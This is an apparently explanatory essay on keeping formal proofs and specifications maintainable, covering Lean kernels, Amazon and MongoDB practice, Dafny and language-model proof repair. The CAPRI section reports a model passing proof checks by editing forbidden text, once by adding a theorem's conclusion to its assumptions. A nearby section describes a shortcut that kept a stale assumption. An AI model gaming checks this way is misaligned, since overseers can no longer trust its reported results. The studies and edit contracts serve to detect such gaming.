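Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included `lake check`, a command that exports a project's finished proofs and rechecks them in an isolated process. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of its consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers.

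The consistency theorem states that everything con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory, which means that one can interpret all the accepted definitions and theorems as facts about sets. If set theory is consistent, no contradiction can be a fact about sets, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. The theorem rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, and this check is the best evidence that the summer's bugs did not affect the library.

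The consistency proof covers con-leche's code but not the Lean compiler and runtime, where the counter bug was. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, refines the original algorithm. A compiler or runtime fault would have to occur in both languages to cause errors in both kernels.

Paulson (2026), the Isabelle developer, is critical of independent checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which one had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He also argues that Lean puts too much into its kernel. He prefers a design in which only a few basic rules of inference can create a theorem, and the system doesn't need to store complete proofs for later checking.

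Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught the faults Selsam had found. This answers Paulson only in part, because the faults came to light through Selsam's deliberate search, not through nanoda. Nanoda also accepted two of the false proofs described above. A second kernel probably helps more against accidents than against attacks. An honest proof that triggers a bug in one kernel is unlikely to trigger a different bug in another, but an attacker can search for a proof that exploits both. Kernels can also share a bug, as when Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for such types was translated from the official kernel's.

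Someone who runs all the kernels still has to trust several things. Con-leche's theorem assumes that set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the theorem's proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. The compilers, the processor, the arithmetic software and the tool that linked con-ron to con-leche must also work correctly. Since version 4.34.0, Lean has refused to build with older releases of one arithmetic library because their bugs could lead to wrong results. Finally, the exported file must contain the theorem that people think they are checking, with the definitions they have in mind.

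Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines of Lean, and another project has more than 50 million. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects of this size.

### What to keep for a later recheck

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows how quickly even small proofs need attention. The site rechecked its 26 published Lean files in response to advice from the Xena Project. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean release. In 13 places, the site's text claimed more than the files proved. For eight theorems, Lean now listed an axiom that the site's pages did not mention.

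The site illustrates the last problem with a one-line proof about even numbers. The same proof depends on two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0. Lean had removed a fact from its core library, so it automatically used another proof of that fact, which depends on the axiom of choice. The theorem's meaning did not change, but a stored list of axioms is only accurate for the Lean version that produced it.

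Someone who wants to recheck a Lean proof years later should therefore keep:

- the source files, the exact Lean version and the exact version of every package, preferably with copies of the packages in case their websites disappear;
- the exported proof, which a kernel can check without rerunning the proof commands, so renamed lemmas and changed simplification rules cannot break it;
- any special settings, since Lean 4.34.0, for example, limits the numbers its kernel computes to 128 MB unless the user raises the limit;
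- the informal statement, the reviewer's decision, fingerprints of the definitions, and the list of axioms with the Lean version that produced it.

Rebuilding the proof from source requires the old Lean version, but the final check of the exported proof should use current kernels, because the old kernel may contain bugs that people have since found. Current kernels may reject some unusual definitions that older ones accepted. For instance, version 4.34.0 tightened the rules for nested types, but Lean already enforced those rules on definitions entered in the normal way, so the change should not affect ordinary proofs.

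## Amazon and MongoDB: specifications kept beside production code

The maintainers of seL4, CompCert and Mathlib know how to write proofs, but the programmers who change production code every day at Amazon and MongoDB have no such training. Any specification of that code has to be updated as they change it. Engineers at both companies have described how they tried to do this, including what failed.

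### s2n: proofs that run with every code change

Amazon's s2n is an open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that browsers and servers use to encrypt their connections. It had fewer than 10,000 lines of code when Galois, a verification company, helped prove parts of it correct. Earlier attempts had required too much work from developers whenever they changed the code, so in November 2016 the engineers added proofs to the automatic tests that run on every proposed change.

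One proof is about HMAC, a method of detecting whether anyone has altered a message. The sender computes a short code from the message *m* and a secret key *K*, and a recipient who has the key repeats the calculation:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = *H*((*K* ⊕ opad) ‖ *H*((*K* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m*))

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and opad and ipad are fixed constants. The proof connects four levels:

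1. a security property, that the codes look random to anyone without the key
2. the formula above, written in Cryptol, a specification language for cryptography
3. a second Cryptol specification, which processes the message in pieces, as it arrives over a network
4. the C code

The upper levels rarely change. The official HMAC standard was updated once between 2002 and 2018, and the update didn't change what the function computes. The C code changes often, so the engineers automated the lower part of the proof as far as they could. They proved the link between levels 1 and 2 in Coq, reusing an existing security proof, and they rerun the Coq proof only if the formula changes.

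For levels 2 and 3, the main fact is that adding piece *a* and then piece *b* has the same effect as adding *a* ‖ *b* at once. By induction, the result does not depend on how the network divides the message. For levels 3 and 4, the tool SAW converts each C function into a logical formula and uses an SMT solver to check whether it always agrees with the Cryptol version. Galois' *Proving Amazon’s s2n correct* reports that this reduced reasoning about 103 lines of HMAC code to reasoning about three lines of Cryptol.

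SAW handles only inputs of a fixed size, and it cannot do induction. The automatic run therefore covers 108 combinations of six hash functions, three key sizes and six message sizes, in about ten minutes. The engineers chose the sizes to reach every branch of the code, but TLS allows messages of up to 16 kilobytes, so the run is not a full proof. The verification also assumes that the hash functions are correct.

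In roughly the first year, the server reran the proofs 956 times, and the engineers had to update the proofs by hand three times, or about once per 319 runs. Many runs involved no change to the verified code, so the rate per relevant change must have been higher. The engineers finished each update before the code review ended.

The engineers usually didn't have to update the proofs when the body of a function was rewritten, but sometimes did when its arguments or the data it shares with other functions changed. One data structure has around 50 fields, and the engineers arranged the proofs so that adding a field doesn't break them if it doesn't affect the verified calculation. But this also means the proof still passes if someone adds a field that stores sensitive data where it shouldn't be. The engineers also guard against faults in the proof tools by inserting realistic mistakes into the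 code and checking that the proofs then fail.

### When a proof delays a release

In *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*, Dodds (2022) describes Galois's later experience. In one deployment, SAW had been running for more than four years, through hundreds of code changes. Many small changes needed no proof work, but some needed a lot, either because the new code called for a different mathematical argument or because the solver was sensitive to small differences in the formula.

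A failed proof blocks the release, and Dodds warns that the team will probably switch off a proof that does this without good reason. For the same reason, a proof must generally finish within an hour, and often within 20 minutes. Large SAW proofs can take several hours, so Galois splits them into parts that run in parallel. Its engineers must also keep up with each customer's build and test systems, which may change more often than the code.

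According to Galois' *Proofs Should Repair Themselves*, an expert must still rebuild the inside of the proof by hand once programmers restructure the code beyond a certain point, even if the new code has no defects. The three manual updates to s2n are therefore a guide to ordinary edits of small, standardised algorithms, but may be a poor guide to a redesign.

Dodds considers the specifications at the edge of the verified code the riskiest. They describe how libraries behave and how the rest of the program will call the verified functions. If a proof assumes that an input is positive and code elsewhere starts to pass negative numbers, the proof check still passes, but the theorem no longer covers what the program does. Galois tests such specifications against the real system where it can and prefers interfaces that rarely change.

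Amazon has since extended the approach. *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) lists proofs for several algorithms in Amazon's general cryptographic library. The proof for one digital-signature method takes 703 seconds. The listed results apply to Intel-type processors with particular instructions, so users have to check the configuration, as they do with seL4. For the arithmetic behind some other methods, Amazon uses hand-written assembly code that its engineers verified in the proof assistant HOL Light, and they publish the scripts that rerun those proofs from scratch.

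### ShardStore: a specification that programmers can run

ShardStore is a program that manages disks on the machines where Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps customers' data. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe how they checked ShardStore while a full-time team was still adding features. They judged full verification impractical for a system of this size and complexity, and accepted weaker guarantees in return for checks the team could maintain.

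Their specifications are *reference models*, small programs that offer the same operations as a component of ShardStore but work much more simply. For example, ShardStore's index, which records where data is on the disk, uses an elaborate structure designed for speed, while its reference model is an ordinary lookup table in memory. A test program generates a random sequence of operations, applies each one to both versions and compares the results. The team runs tens of millions of sequences before every deployment.

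Random testing can easily miss rare situations. Suppose we test the gate program with random sequences of 100 operations in which *enter* and *leave* are equally likely. The chance that a sequence ever fills the room to 50 is less than one in a million, so the tests would almost never reach the code that keeps the gate shut. If *enter* is instead chosen four times out of five, the number inside grows by 0.6 per operation on average, and the room is full after about 83 operations.

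The ShardStore engineers adjust the odds in a similar way, for instance by making a test more likely to read data it has already written. Their tests still missed a bug after a programmer added a cache. All the tests used a very large cache, so they seldom reached the code that handles data missing from it. Someone later introduced a bug in that code, and a reviewer found it by reading the code. When the engineers made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug too. The specification was still correct, but the tests rarely exercised the code that contained the bug. The team now measures which lines the tests reach.

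The reference models totaled 450 lines, about 1% of ShardStore's 44,048. The test programs that compare the models with ShardStore added 8,422 lines. Together, the models and tests were 20% of the size of ShardStore's code, compared with the three to ten times that Bornholt and colleagues cite for fully verified storage systems.

The specialists first wrote models in specialized modeling languages, but switched to Rust, the language of ShardStore, after discussing long-term maintenance with the team. Programmers could then also use the models in place of real components in their ordinary tests. Someone who adds an operation often has to update the model to get those tests working, so the model is harder to neglect.

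Two specialists worked on the models and tests for nine months and a third for three months, a total of 21 person-months. The programmers, who had no experience of formal methods, then took over most of the work. By 2021 they had been the last to edit 18% of the lines in the tests. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, a set of slides about the same project, puts their share of the models at 20% and says a third of the engineers had written models or checks. These figures show that non-specialists can maintain such specifications, but they come from the project's early years, when most of the lines were still the specialists' work.

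The checks kept 16 faults from reaching customers, including two in the reference models. One model could reuse an identifier that other code assumed was unique. A failed comparison shows only that the model and the program disagree, so a person has to work out which is wrong. The tests also miss any mistake that the model and the program share.

### MongoDB: two ways to compare a model with the code

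MongoDB, a database company, specifies some of its most intricate algorithms in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and permitted steps between them. A program called a model checker searches the possible states for violations of the desired properties. This can show that the design is sound, but it doesn't examine the product's code. *Two attempts to compare a TLA+ spec with a C++ implementation* describes the engineers' worry that the spec and the code might diverge as both change, even if they matched at first.

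Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, looks back on two experiments from 2020. A *behaviour* is a sequence of states that a system can go through. The code conforms to the specification if every behaviour of the code is also a behaviour of the specification:

*B*(code) ⊆ *B*(specification)

*Trace-checking* tests whether code conforms to its specification. Engineers run the code, record the states it passes through, and use a model checker to determine whether the specification permits that sequence. *Test-case generation* works in the other direction, taking behaviours from the specification and testing whether the code can follow them.

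Davis and a colleague, Judah Schvimer, tried trace-checking on the main database server. MongoDB usually runs on three servers, one of which, the leader, accepts all changes to the data. The existing specification described how the servers learn which changes are safely stored. The two engineers added recording code to the server, ran about 300 existing tests and a program that creates random network failures, and converted the logs into TLA+. The recorded behaviour never matched the specification.

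One reason was a deliberate simplification. When leadership passes from server 1 to server 2, the specification treats the change as a single step:

(leader, follower, follower) → (follower, leader, follower)

In the real system, server 1 steps down first, so for a moment there is no leader:

(leader, follower, follower) → (follower, follower, follower) → (follower, leader, follower)

The specification has no such step. This simplification was reasonable because the specification was not originally meant to model elections, but it made an exact comparison impossible. Davis and Schvimer tried and failed to correct for it when they converted the logs. They now think they should have made the specification more realistic.

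They had also spent a month finding a way to record a consistent state, because many parts of the server run at once and no single lock stops them all. After ten weeks they gave up. Most of the work was specific to this specification, so they would have had to start almost from the beginning with the next.

Max Hirschhorn's experiment with test-case generation went much better. He worked on a database for mobile devices that lets several users edit the same data offline and merges their changes later. The company had recently rewritten the server's merging code in another language, so it urgently needed to know whether the old and new versions agreed. Hirschhorn translated 21 merge rules for lists, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+ in two weeks. The model checker crashed on one combination of edits, which revealed that the algorithm could loop forever. The C++ code had the same fault.

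He then limited the model to three participants, each making one edit to a list of three items. This left 4,913 behaviours, and a program turned each into a test. These tests covered every branch of the merging code. The handwritten tests had covered 21% of the branches, and millions of runs with a random-input tool had covered 92%.

The second experiment benefited from a specification that followed the code closely, merging rules that gave predictable results, and limits that kept the number of behaviours small. But a specification translated from code may copy the code's mistakes, a risk the PikeOS team also faced. The model checker exposed one such mistake because the mistake violated a general property, but it would not detect a rule that merges every copy in the same unwanted way. We also cannot learn from this experiment how the specification would have aged, because MongoDB has since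 discontinued the product.

In 2025 Davis still thought trace-checking was worthwhile, but said that if he were starting again he would make the specification and code agree from the start, fix every later discrepancy immediately, and record events that are easy to observe, such as network messages. He cites the Confidential Consortium Framework, whose engineers faced a similar problem with a large existing C++ program. Over months of work, they made the specifications and code agree, found some bugs and set up continuous checks.

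MongoDB has also returned to test-case generation. In 2025 Demirbas, a colleague of Davis, presented a TLA+ model of database transactions with separate modules for the transaction protocol and the storage beneath it. This separation lets engineers generate tests for the company's storage engine without modelling the whole server in the same detail. MongoDB hopes that language models will eventually write such specifications, once engineers have built the software that compares them with the code.

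### How often contracts change

*Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) provides broader evidence on whether specifications keep up with code. It covers more than 7,700 revisions of 21 open-source projects written in Eiffel, C# and Java. The programmers had written contracts like those in Verisoft XT, as well as invariants for whole classes of data. A program can check these as it runs and report an error if one is false. Most of the projects did not use them for proofs.

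For each project, the researchers counted the revisions in which some function's code and contract both changed, and those in which some function's code changed but its contract did not. Changes to code alone were more frequent in all 21 projects. If each project had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of such complete agreement would be

2 / 2²¹ ≈ 0.00000095

or about one in a million. The difference was smaller, but still clear, when they left out functions that had no contract.

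When contracts did change, programmers added conditions more often than they removed them, though the effect was small and, for class invariants, could easily have been due to chance. A stronger postcondition guarantees more to a function's callers, while a stronger precondition requires more of them and can make an existing call invalid. The researchers counted conditions instead of analysing their meaning, but when they checked 277 changes by hand, the direction they had inferred from the counts was wrong for only 11.

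Contracts may seldom change because programmers improve the inside of a function while its purpose stays the same, or because they neglect the contract. Estler and colleagues favour the first explanation, because a contract that contradicts the code soon causes an error when the program runs. But these errors reveal only contradictions. Suppose the gate program has a postcondition that the number of people is between 0 and 50. If the fire authority lowers the limit to 40 and a programmer changes only the code, the postcondition is still true, so no error appears even though the contract gives the old limit.

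Most of these contracts were also very simple. In the C# projects, between 80% and 96% of preconditions included a check that some data exists, and in all three languages contracts rarely described every item in a collection. An existence check can stay the same through almost any redesign. A full specification describes what a function must achieve, so more changes are likely to affect it. It may also need supporting invariants, and changing one of those can mean redoing many proofs, as it did in seL4. We therefore can't infer from the contracts study how much work a full specification would need.

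The selection of projects may also make the results look better than they are. The researchers looked for programmers who used contracts seriously. Of 44 Java projects that officially used a contract notation, only six had enough contracts and revisions to qualify. Two of the C# projects were verification tools, one of them Dafny.

### How Dafny developers find errors in specifications

Dafny programmers write fuller contracts and prove them, so a wrong contract can give them unjustified confidence. For *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who had worked on Dafny projects of more than 500 lines, in areas such as cryptography, storage and access control. Most used tests as well as proofs, and six used tests specifically to compare a specification with an existing program or with expected behaviour.

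The most convincing tests used real data. One participant's team ran its verified program in "shadow mode", where it received the same requests as the production program, but its answers were only compared, not used. Although the team had already tested the program extensively with random inputs, it still found seven or eight differences over several months in shadow mode. A proof could not have found them, because they were differences between the verified program and the one customers relied on.

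Ten participants used code review. Reviewers generally skip the proofs, since the tool has checked them, and focus on the specifications. One participant recalled a clear case of specification drift, in which programmers had changed the code but not the contracts that described it. Dafny assumes that contracts for outside libraries are correct, so it can keep proving results from an outdated contract. Some teams therefore test these contracts separately or add checks that stop the program when an assumption fails.

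Reviewers also look for preconditions that the proof doesn't need. In the study's example, a discount function requires a price of at least 0 and a percentage between 0 and 100, and its postcondition guarantees only that the result is not negative. The proof would succeed without the upper limit of 100, which suggests that the postcondition is too weak. The study's proposed fix is to add that the result never exceeds a positive price. For a 20% discount on a price of 100, the contract would still accept both 20, the amount of the discount, and 80, the price after it.

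Reviews of verified code are often large, because one change may alter the specification, the code with its proof, and the Java or other code that Dafny generates from it. Several participants also read the generated code, and one saw a fully proved routine fail its tests because the translation was wrong. Two participants use Duvet, a tool from Amazon's AWS Labs that copies each written requirement into the code as a comment, next to the contract that expresses it. Reviewers can then compare the two, but the team has to maintain the comments as well.

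Several participants also saw benefits in verification when code changes. They said that a failed proof shows which behaviour a change affects, and that they could try optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky. People with such views are probably overrepresented, since the researchers found participants partly through their own contacts and Dafny's maintainers. The interviews also provide no count of specification errors, so we cannot tell from them what share review and testing catch.

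## Proofs written and repaired by language models

Like most of the people described so far, the Dafny programmers in those interviews had to get their proofs accepted themselves. Language models can now do much of this work. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that they would make verification far cheaper and therefore far more common. A model may write nonsense, but the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. However, the checker can't detect a wrong specification. Language models might therefore end the maintenance problem, or they might still leave people to make sure the specifications are right.

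Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows what models can do when the specification is beyond dispute. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents wrote the 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. They produced about six billion output tokens (word fragments), or roughly 460 per line. A tool confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one already in Mathlib, so nobody had to review a new statement. Mathematicians will also never need to change the existing statement.

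Even this proof may need maintenance. In a technical note, Anthropic describes it as mostly machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Because it isn't part of the library, Mathlib's contributors won't repair it when they rename a lemma it uses.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, reported a similar effort for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents Claude's proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs, a method called *fuzzing*.

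A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary data to a library and reports any crash, so it already implies a specification that no input should cause a crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic converted such tests automatically into formal specifications. Claude then proved in Rocq that the compiled program exits normally for every input below 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the number of tests as 239.

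A fuzzer that tried a million inputs per second would need about 10²⁵ years to cover all 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte inputs. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One of the faults was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs totalling about 180 million lines, 180 times the length of the seL4 proof in 2021. According to OpenNET, the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions typically has 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody is likely to read proofs this long, so confidence in the result has to come from the checker, the specifications and the model of the machine.

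Proving properties of compiled code removes the compiler from the trusted base, so these proofs do not depend on the gate's assumption A1. But they hold only within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The model leaves out faults caused by several threads running at once, dynamic linking (loading further libraries when a program starts) and misbehaving hardware. The property is also weak, because a library that returned the wrong answer for every input would satisfy it as long as it did not crash.

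The team also tried stronger specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, meets the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows the behaviour of CPython, the usual implementation. The team compared the two directly by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET describes the remaining 850 or so as known edge cases.

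Each combination of library release, compiler and processor needs its own proof, because each theorem covers only the machine instructions it was proved for. A new release changes those instructions, and recompiling the same source code with a newer compiler can change them too. Most computers and phones use x86 or Arm processors, so the copies of these libraries that people run every day consist of different instructions from the ones Claude verified.

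The specification should last longer, because the requirement that a program not crash applies to every version. But changes to the code can still leave gaps in it. If a new release adds a function that the fuzz test never calls, the proof does not cover that function. If a programmer deletes an assertion, the proof guarantees less, and no error message appears.

Machine-written proofs also leave the rest of the trusted base unchanged. The blog kirancodes describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data below 1 GB returns the original. In 105 million fuzzing runs, another agent found no memory faults in the verified code but did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. The theorem is also weaker than it seems, because on its own it would hold for two programs that copied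 their input without compressing it.

### How many proofs survive a refactoring

*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* tests whether old proofs still work after a program changes, using 185 small Lean programming tasks. If most did, there would be little to regenerate. The researchers refactored the programs automatically and kept a new version only if Lean could prove that it gave the same result as the old one for every input. They then rechecked the original proof, unchanged, against the new program.

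Of the 458 new versions, 180 gave the whole calculation a temporary name and 178 moved it into a separate helper function. The others swapped the two sides of an operation such as addition (50), reversed an if-condition (32), or moved one branch of an if-statement into a helper (18).

Three models trained to write proofs produced most of the machine-written ones, with five attempts at each of 189 tasks. People had supplied reference proofs for 46 of the easier tasks. The table shows the average share of new versions for which a proof still worked.

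| Source of the proofs | Tasks with a valid proof | All refactorings | Code moved into a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46 | 47.9% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 31 | 59.3% | 13.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 29 | 64.6% | 26.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 26 | 64.5% | 26.0% |

The machine-written proofs also did better on tasks that had both kinds of proof, by 16 to 20 percentage points overall. This does not show that models generally write more durable proofs than people, because the comparison covers at most 25 short programs and the people who wrote the reference proofs only wanted to check the benchmark. The three models also left more than 80% of the tasks unproved, and they are much smaller than the models used for the Fermat proof.

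The reference proofs failed so often because 45 of the 46 begin by *unfolding* the program, which means replacing its name with its definition. Suppose a proof about the gate starts by unfolding `enter`, and a programmer moves the code of `enter` into `enter_helper`. Unfolding `enter` now produces only a call to `enter_helper`, so the next command has nothing to simplify. Adding the helper's name to the proof usually repairs it.

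The researchers tried predefined edits of this kind, each changing a single identifier. The edits repaired 51 of 54 eligible reference proofs that had failed after code moved into a helper, and 58 of 85 machine-written ones, or 78% overall.

Survival is therefore a poor measure of maintenance work. If 100 refactorings each moved code into a helper, about 96 proofs would fail at the reference proofs' survival rate, but one-word edits would repair all but about 5. At the rate for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, only 73 would fail, but about 23 of those would need more than a one-word edit. The reference proofs would then break more often but take less work to maintain. This comparison is rough, because the repair rate for machine-written proofs combines several models and covers only the failures that the researchers considered eligible. They did not measure how long any repair would take.

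### Proofs about seL4

An operating-system kernel is much harder to verify than a program of a few lines. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, tested a method on theorems from the proof of the seL4 kernel. They first gave two general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, a theorem that an expert had proved in three steps. Both models misused one of seL4's special proof commands and cited lemmas that don't exist. Showing them Isabelle's error messages did not help.

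He and colleagues instead trained small models on existing seL4 proofs. At each step, the model receives what remains to be proved and suggests several next commands. If Isabelle rejects a command, a program tries to correct it, for example by replacing a lemma that doesn't exist with a similar one that does. Other tools look for counterexamples and discard any proof attempt that has led to a false statement. The search continues from the most promising remaining state. If it gets stuck, Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof.

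The best version of the new system proved 77.6% of the theorems in the benchmark. An earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8%. Working with the new system reduced experts' proof-writing effort by an average of 71.1%.

That reduction may not apply to the manual effort on seL4, because He and colleagues measured only proof writing, and their benchmark supplied every theorem's statement. The seL4 team also had to find the invariants and, when a change such as adding reply capabilities made some of them false, decide what should replace them. The models had also learned from the seL4 team's proofs, and developers adding a new kind of module often lack comparable examples.

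### An edit contract for repairs

A model that has to get a proof accepted can change the theorem instead. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, studied this risk after finding the weakened safety theorem for the two water tanks. They treat the model as an untrusted supplier of changes and give it a *contract*, a file that states what it may edit. For the gate, such a contract might look like this:

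```
theorem:    never_overfull
may edit:   only the proof of this theorem
forbidden:  sorry, oops, axiomatization, oracle
must pass:  the full Isabelle check
attempts:   4
```

The forbidden commands are ways to avoid proving something. For example, `sorry` tells Isabelle to accept a statement without a proof.

A repair must pass two independent tests. Isabelle must accept the new version, and a separate program must confirm that the model stayed within the contract. That program compares the old and new files byte by byte outside the permitted region and rejects any difference, even a harmless extra space. This keeps the program simple, but it also means the program cannot approve a useful change to a definition. ProofPatch instead compares the meaning of statements and definitions.

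Researchers tested five ways of using GPT-5.6 to repair 12 broken proofs from four Isabelle projects. They ran each method three times on each proof, 180 runs in all. The model produced 138 valid repairs. Isabelle also accepted six invalid ones, in which the model had edited text it was not allowed to change. In one of these, the theorem was meant to show that a property still holds after renaming, and the model made the proof trivial by adding that conclusion to the assumptions.

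| What the model could edit | Attempts | First error message supplied at the start | Valid repairs, of 36 | Accepted by Isabelle but outside the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 1 | no | 22 | 0 |
| Whole file | 1 | yes | 24 | 0 |
| Whole file | up to 4 | yes | 31 | 3 |
| Whole file | up to 4 | no | 32 | 3 |
| Only the proof | up to 4 | yes | 29 | 0 |

The six cases are about 4% of the 144 accepted versions, but all six came from the two methods that gave the model several attempts and the whole file. Those methods also repaired the most proofs, and for them the share is 6 of 69, or nearly 9%. Letting the model edit only the proof removed the problem but also lost two valid repairs. With 12 tasks, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

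The repairs took little compute. All 180 runs together used just under two million tokens, or about 14,400 per valid repair. The methods were less reliable on real failures than on artificial ones. Six tasks came from the projects' own histories, and the researchers created the other six by deleting a working proof. All three methods that allowed several attempts repaired every artificial failure, but each succeeded in only 11 to 14 of 18 runs on the historical ones. None of the methods could repair one particular historical failure, although a person had previously done so. A benchmark made only of deleted proofs would therefore overestimate how well a model can maintain a real project.

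### A change that made the old invariant false

A contract that protects every statement from change works only if the statements are still right. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a statement had to change. CertiGC is a verified *garbage collector*, a part of a running program that finds data no longer in use and frees its memory. It sorts objects by age into generations, because most data is needed only briefly. It can then clear out a young generation without examining all the older objects. To do this safely, it must account for every pointer from an older object to a younger one.

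At first, CertiGC supported only programs that never change an object after creating it. An older object could not point to a younger one, because the younger one did not exist when the program filled in the older object's fields. The proof used this fact as an invariant:

- Old invariant: no older object points to a younger one.

The developers then wanted to support programs that update existing objects. Suppose a program changes a field of an object in generation 2 so that it points to an object in generation 0. The old invariant is now false. The new collector therefore keeps a list of such fields, the *remembered set*, and treats everything they point to as still in use. The proof needed a different invariant:

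- New invariant: whenever an older object points to a younger one, the remembered set contains the field that holds the pointer.

People had already written much of the new version, including the remembered set and a verified function to process it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repaired the proofs of the two main collection functions, then the proof of the overall theorem that a collection preserves the structure of all the data the program can still reach. Codex also proposed the new invariant and wrote its first formal definition. Wang reviewed it and judged it the right condition.

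The easiest repair would have been to keep the old invariant as an assumption. Rocq would have accepted the result, but the theorem would have excluded exactly the programs the new version was meant to support. Another shortcut was to require more of the program before each step of the collection, but Wang's instructions ruled this out for the step that scans copied objects.

Part of the first shortcut remained even after Rocq had accepted the main theorem. An audit then found the old condition in the specification of the C code. The theorem was correct, but the proof connecting it to the code still assumed that no older object pointed to a younger one. This was a stale assumption in the gate's terms, and Codex and Wang removed it only because they checked every premise after the proof had passed.

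Wang presents this as one supervised project, not a controlled experiment, and did not measure whether Codex saved time. The case still shows that a model can help with more than routine repairs. It also shows why a byte-by-byte contract cannot cover all maintenance. Protecting the old invariant would have made a correct repair impossible, but allowing any new invariant would have let a harmful one through.

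### When the model also writes the specification

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could take over the specifications as well. Claude Opus 4.8 had to write correct code changes for 500 real bug reports and feature requests for Python projects. It resolved 85.0% of them without a formal specification and 95.1% with a correct one, which cut the failures by about two-thirds. When it had to write its own specification and prove its code against it, it did no better than without one.

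Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of the others described part of the required behaviour and left the rest open. One task in the collection illustrates how this can happen. A plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's limits from too few points. The correct specification has two main conditions:

1. Every point is inside the box.
2. Each side of the box touches at least one point.

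Without the second condition, a box a thousand times too large would pass. The plot would no longer be cut off, but the histogram would be too small to see.

Of the specifications from unsuccessful attempts, 92% failed the audit, compared with 51% of those from successful attempts. These figures must be based on a different count from the 56% pass rate, because if at least 51% failed in both groups, at most 49% could have passed overall.

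The improvement to 95.1% is probably an upper limit on what a specification can contribute, because the researchers' software wrote the correct specifications after seeing the right answer, then checked that they did not reveal it to the model. People who maintain software have to write the specification first. But tests alone were not a good substitute, since about a quarter of the changes that passed all the tests were still wrong for some input.

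The verified part of each task is also small. Ma and colleagues verify only the new or changed code. They use axioms to describe the functions that this code calls, and they test the axioms with random inputs. Like Dafny's contracts for outside libraries, these axioms can become outdated while the proof still passes.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for the company Runtime Verification, describes similar problems found in other studies. In one study, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. In another, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several servers. Claude returned essentially the specification from a well-known paper about the underlying algorithm. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

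Tolmach and Klaus also give an example of a single wrong type that makes a theorem worthless. It starts with a deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. A model translated the statement into Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. The false statement then became provable, because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5 and anything follows from a condition that is never true.

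Runtime Verification sells help with such problems, so its staff have a commercial reason to emphasise them. But the audit in SWE-PROOF supports their main claim, that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification but takes little confidence from the label "formally verified", because people use it for many different things.

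### Regenerating proofs at each release

If a model can write a proof in hours, a team could discard the old proof at every release and generate a new one. The team would no longer need to know why a script from 2021 fails in 2026, or to avoid automatically generated names. Much of the advice from the Isabelle and ACL2 communities on maintaining proofs would become unnecessary.

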